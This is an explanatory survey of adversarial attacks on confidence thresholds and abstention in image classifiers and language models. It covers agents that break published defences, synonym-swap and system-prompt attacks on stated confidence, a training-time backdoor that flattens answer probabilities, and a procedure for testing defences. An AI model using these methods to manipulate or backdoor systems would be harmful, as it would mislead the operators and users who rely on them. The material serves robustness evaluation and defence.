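AI agents can already break some published defences without human help. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 51 implementations of real defences, taken from researchers' own code, and 24 simplified ones written as exercises. The agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and must write a program that alters each image by no more than a fixed amount. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy falls below half its original level. The last two rows come from a later version of *AutoAdvExBench*.

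| Agent's model | Exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The other 63% of real defences aren't necessarily robust. Much of the difficulty was getting old research code to work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defences running in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22, made a single-step attack work on 13 and broke 11. In the first version of the benchmark, no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the TensorFlow library, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have.

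These scores come from models released in 2024 and 2025, so they are better read as a minimum for what agents can do at the end of 2026. Agents have since started to invent attacks too. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents devised algorithms that beat more than 30 existing methods for attacking language models.

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own. That is still a good argument against relying on a fixed set of attacks, but a weaker one against using AI agents, which can read a defence's code, write an attack for it and revise the attack when it fails. If an agent's attack succeeds, the defence is broken, but an agent may fail only because it couldn't get the code to run.

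### A test procedure

1. Choose τ using clean inputs that play no other part in the test, for example so that 99% of correctly classified ones pass. Report clean accuracy and the rejection rate at that τ.
2. State the budget and its norm, and give the attacker the weights, the rejection rule and τ.
3. Pick an objective whose best possible value is an accepted mistake. For a confidence threshold above 50%, run the maximum-confidence attack towards every wrong class. For a separate detector, try selective and orthogonal steps as well as a weighted sum.
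4. Check that the gradients haven't vanished, and add attacks that use no gradients or take them from another network.
5. Increase the number of steps and restarts until the error stops rising. Count an image as a failure if any run gets a wrong answer accepted.
6. Look for impossible results. A larger budget in the same norm should never lower the error, and knowing about the detector should never weaken the attack. With an unlimited budget, robust accuracy should fall to about zero, because the attacker can swap in a genuine image of another class.
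7. Report robust accuracy with detection at the chosen τ, the robust accuracy of the same network without rejection, and the share of inputs that an attacker can force the system to reject.
8. Compare the result with the best known classifier at half the budget. If the detector implies a much better classifier, go back to step 3 and look for a stronger attack.
9. Publish the code and the trained network so that other people, and their agents, can attack them.

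## Does the same hold for the confidence of language models?

Language models also compute logits and softmax probabilities, so an attacker can in principle manipulate their confidence much as with image classifiers. In experiments, small changes to a question can alter a model's answer, its confidence or both. But the evidence is weaker than for images. Most of the experiments described here lowered confidence instead of raising a wrong answer's confidence above a threshold, and all of them used models released in 2024 or earlier.

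### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A language model generates its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Before each one, it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax turns these logits into probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D" work like those of an image classifier with four classes. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of abstention in language models, reports that researchers widely use token probabilities to measure uncertainty. It also describes the familiar rule of abstaining when confidence is below a threshold.

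An answer of several tokens needs a single confidence score, and a common choice is the average of the logarithms of the token probabilities. If an answer's three tokens have probabilities of 90%, 80% and 50%, their product is 36%, and the average logarithm, converted back to a probability, is 71%.

Both figures describe one wording, but the same answer can be worded in many ways. Suppose a model answers the same question ten times, writing "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times, "The capital is Paris" twice and "Lyon" once. No wording appears in more than 40% of the answers, but nine of the ten name Paris. A measure called semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning before it calculates the uncertainty, so here it would use 90% for Paris and 10% for Lyon.

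The other kind of confidence is a figure the model writes out, such as "90% sure". Anyone can ask for this stated confidence, even from a commercial model whose probabilities are hidden. The model generates the figure as text, like the rest of its answer, so it need not match the token probabilities.

### Replacing words instead of shifting pixels

An attacker who has the model's weights can still calculate gradients, because the model converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it. But the attacker can't change a word by a small amount, the way they could change a pixel by 8/255. *Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) notes that turning a gradient step back into real tokens tends to produce unnatural text. Many attackers therefore try replacement words one at a time and keep those that help.

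There is also no agreed standard for the size of a change to a text. Formento and colleagues accept an altered text if a separate model rates its similarity to the original at 0.84 or higher. This is a weaker safeguard than a pixel limit, because adding a single "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Some apparent mistakes may therefore be reasonable answers to a text whose meaning has changed.

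Hiding the logits doesn't stop this kind of search, because stated confidence can guide it instead. The attack by Formento and colleagues works as follows:

1. Ask the model for several guesses at the text's class and a confidence level for each, from "Highest" to "Lowest".
2. Combine the guesses into a score for each class, giving more weight to the confident ones.
3. Replace a word with a synonym, and keep the change if the current class's score falls.
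4. Continue with other words, up to five in all, until the class changes.

They tested it on two small open models. The last column shows the better of two existing attacks that optimise using only the model's final answers.

| Model | Task | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Right answers changed | Right answers changed, best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Film reviews, positive or negative | 90.6% | 72.7% | 19.7% | 9.7% |
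| Llama-3-8B | News topics | 61.6% | 43.1% | 30.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes-or-no reasoning | 60.2% | 32.7% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Film reviews, positive or negative | 87.9% | 71.8% | 17.9% | 16.1% |
| Mistral-7B | News topics | 66.0% | 40.8% | 38.3% | 26.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Yes-or-no reasoning | 59.9% | 36.2% | 39.3% | 31.0% |

Stated confidence helped the attacker in every case, though sometimes only a little. The attack worked best on the yes-or-no questions, where the models' accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing, so the models were probably close to undecided on many of them.

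The attack normally stops when the class changes, but Formento and colleagues also let it continue on a favourable film review. Llama-3-8B gave these scores:

| Words replaced | Latest replacement | Model's answer | Score for "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | Positive | 13% |
| 1 | "refreshingly" → "blithely" | Positive | 33% |
| 2 | "look" → "heed" | Negative | 78% |
| 3 | "fanciful" → "awesome" | Negative | 94% |
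| 4 | "humor" → "fun" | Negative | 97% |
| 5 | "serious" → "deeply" | Negative | 97% |

With a threshold of 90%, the system would reject the review after two replacements and accept the wrong answer after three. "Blithely" might make the review a little less favourable, but "awesome" should make it more favourable, and the negative score still rose. The attack therefore seems to exploit the model's errors and not just a change of meaning. Formento and colleagues saw similar behaviour in multiple examples but don't report how often the attack could reach a given confidence.

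### Attacks that lower stated confidence

In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) searched for wording changes that lower a model's stated confidence, which could make a system reject questions it would otherwise answer. One attack deletes each word in turn to measure its effect on confidence, then replaces words with synonyms, starting with the most influential. Another randomly replaces, swaps or deletes words and looks for edits that lower confidence.

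The main experiments tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 on 200 questions from each of three sets, which covered common misconceptions, medicine and yes-or-no reasoning. Each model gave its confidence in four ways, for example immediately or after reasoning step by step. A smaller experiment tested two stronger models.

| Attack | Model | Average fall in confidence (points) | Questions with lower confidence | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
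|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | 5.8 | 29.3% | 22.2% | 34.9% |
| Random edits | Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | 7.6 | 42.5% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Random edits | Llama-3-70B | 4.7 | 32.5% | 26.6% | 61.5% |
| Random edits | GPT-4o | 4.8 | 37.9% | 13.3% | 32.5% |

The attacks affected confidence on some individual questions more than the averages show. When attacks on the first two models lowered confidence, it fell by about 18 points.

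The changed answers should worry a defender more than the lower confidence. When GPT-3.5 answered the questions on misconceptions directly, random edits reduced its average confidence only from 94.1% to 93.4%, and its confidence fell on just 9% of questions, but 21.6% of its right answers and 50.7% of its wrong ones changed. If both counts describe the same altered questions, more than half of the changed answers came with no loss of confidence, so a threshold would be no more likely to reject them than the originals.

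Attacks that ignore confidence can have the same effect. Obadinma and Zhu compared ordinary film reviews with versions that earlier researchers had altered to cause mistakes. Accuracy fell, but stated confidence dropped by at most 5%.

They also deleted words from the questions, starting with the most important. Even with most of a question gone, average confidence stayed within about 15 points of its original level, while the answers changed more and more often. Confidence that changes so little may be hard to attack, but it isn't much use for deciding when to abstain.

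A different attack adds a fixed string of words to the system prompt, the operator's instructions to the model, without changing the question. Obadinma and Zhu started with random words about uncertainty and repeatedly recombined the strings that lowered confidence most. The final strings lowered average confidence by 10.3 points on Llama-3-8B but only 1.6 on GPT-3.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.8 for random words. A version written in more natural sentences lowered it by 3.4 points on Llama-3-8B and 6.7 on GPT-3.5. The attacker needs to be able to edit the system prompt, but can then affect the model's confidence on every later question.

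The defences they tried against the natural version were largely ineffective on Llama-3-8B. Paraphrasing the prompt changed the stated confidence on between 34% and 92% of unattacked prompts, depending on the questions and how the model gave its confidence. SmoothLLM, which randomly alters characters in copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses, changed it on at least 71% of unattacked prompts. Neither gave much protection against attacked prompts. Two filters meant to catch suspicious text missed most of the attacked prompts in most tests.

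Obadinma and Zhu didn't try to raise the models' confidence. They expected less room to raise it, because the models were usually very confident already. High confidence on unaltered questions doesn't make a rejection threshold safer, though, since a wrong answer may pass it without an attack.

### Telling a model to be confident

In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) tried to induce overconfidence by instructing language models to be confident and avoid hesitation. They then checked how well 19 measures of uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones. Many measures got worse, especially those based on token probabilities in GPT-4o-mini. Measures based on agreement between sampled answers were less affected. One or two typos made little difference to most measures.

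This attack was mild because it used one instruction for each model and did not search for the best wording against each question. An attacker who knew the system relied on agreement could search for wording that makes most samples give the same wrong answer, much as Carlini and Wagner did with dropout.

Choosing a threshold can be difficult even without an attacker. Bakman and colleagues set thresholds to catch a target share of wrong answers, then measured the share actually caught on trivia questions. The table shows the average difference between the target and actual shares, in percentage points, over all targets from 0% to 100%.

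| Measure | Llama-3-8B, threshold set on trivia | Llama-3-8B, set on maths | GPT-4o-mini, set on trivia | GPT-4o-mini, set on maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability of tokens | 3.0 | 10.3 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| Semantic entropy | 3.5 | 7.3 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Stated confidence | 17.2 | 28.0 | 8.4 | 14.2 |

Stated confidence did worst in every column. One likely reason is that models tend to repeat a few high figures, so a slight change in the threshold can accept or reject many answers at once. The results also mean that a τ set on one kind of question may not work on another.

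### Planted triggers

An attacker who can retrain a model can distort its token probabilities directly. Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, did this with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. They retrained each model on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, half of them with the trigger. One part of the training loss kept the model's original answer. On questions with the trigger, the other part pushed the probabilities towards equality by minimising

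D = Σₖ (1/K) · log( (1/K) / pₖ )

where K is the number of options and pₖ is the probability of option k. Suppose a question has six options, and the model gives A 90% and each of the others 2%. D is then 1.49. If training changes this to 20% for A and 16% for each of the others, D falls to 0.004, but A is still the answer. A confidence threshold of 50% would accept the first output and reject the second, so the attacker can force a rejection without changing the answer.

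The simplest trigger was a short string before the final "Answer:". Another changed "Answer:" to "The answer is", and a third rewrote the instructions in Shakespearean style. The short string succeeded on every test question for Qwen2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and on 97.2% for Yi-34B. Zeng and colleagues tested whether the entropy rose and whether the model could rule out fewer options at a chosen error rate, then reported the lower of the two success rates. Neither test required a large change, so a success rate of 100% doesn't mean that a given threshold would reject every question.

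The backdoor partly carried over to new settings. On biomedical questions, it succeeded 57.2% of the time with Mistral-7B and much more often with the other three models. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, it succeeded 76.8% of the time with Mistral-7B and still 100% of the time with the others.

Zeng and colleagues tried three defences on Mistral-7B. Retraining on 2,000 clean questions left the attack's success rate at 100%, and a method that removes unlikely words from the input reduced it only to 98%. Removing the 20% of weights closest to zero reduced it to 76.8%. They did not try to plant a trigger that makes wrong answers confident, which would attack a rejection rule more directly.

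### How often current models abstain on honest questions

Leading models now differ greatly in how readily they admit that they don't know something. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, which runs it, reports a "hallucination rate":

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

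If a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, gets 100 wrong and declines the other 300, its rate is 100 out of the 400 it didn't get right, or 25%. In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In November the firm reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A year earlier, the lowest rate was 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, and the rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times as high (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The firm has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the figures from the two years aren't strictly comparable.

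A low rate shows that a model will abstain, but not that it can answer many questions correctly. A model that declined every question would score 0%.

A high rate can also go with more right answers. The firm's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies about 59% right and 5% wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48, and the firm reported a rate of 50% for it in October, which implies about 65% right and 17% wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 therefore answers more questions correctly, but about 21% of its attempts are wrong, compared with 7% for Gemini 4 Carbon. (This ignores partial answers.)

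These figures don't measure resistance to attack, because nobody worded the questions to mislead a particular model. Suppose a model can't answer 100 questions, and it abstains on 96 and answers the other 4 wrongly, for a wrong-answer rate of 4%. An attacker might find a way to reword each of the 96, without changing the right answer, so that the model gives a confident wrong answer. The published rate would still be 4%, even though the attacker could get a wrong answer to every question. To measure that risk, a tester would have to search for such rewordings and check that the right answer stays the same.
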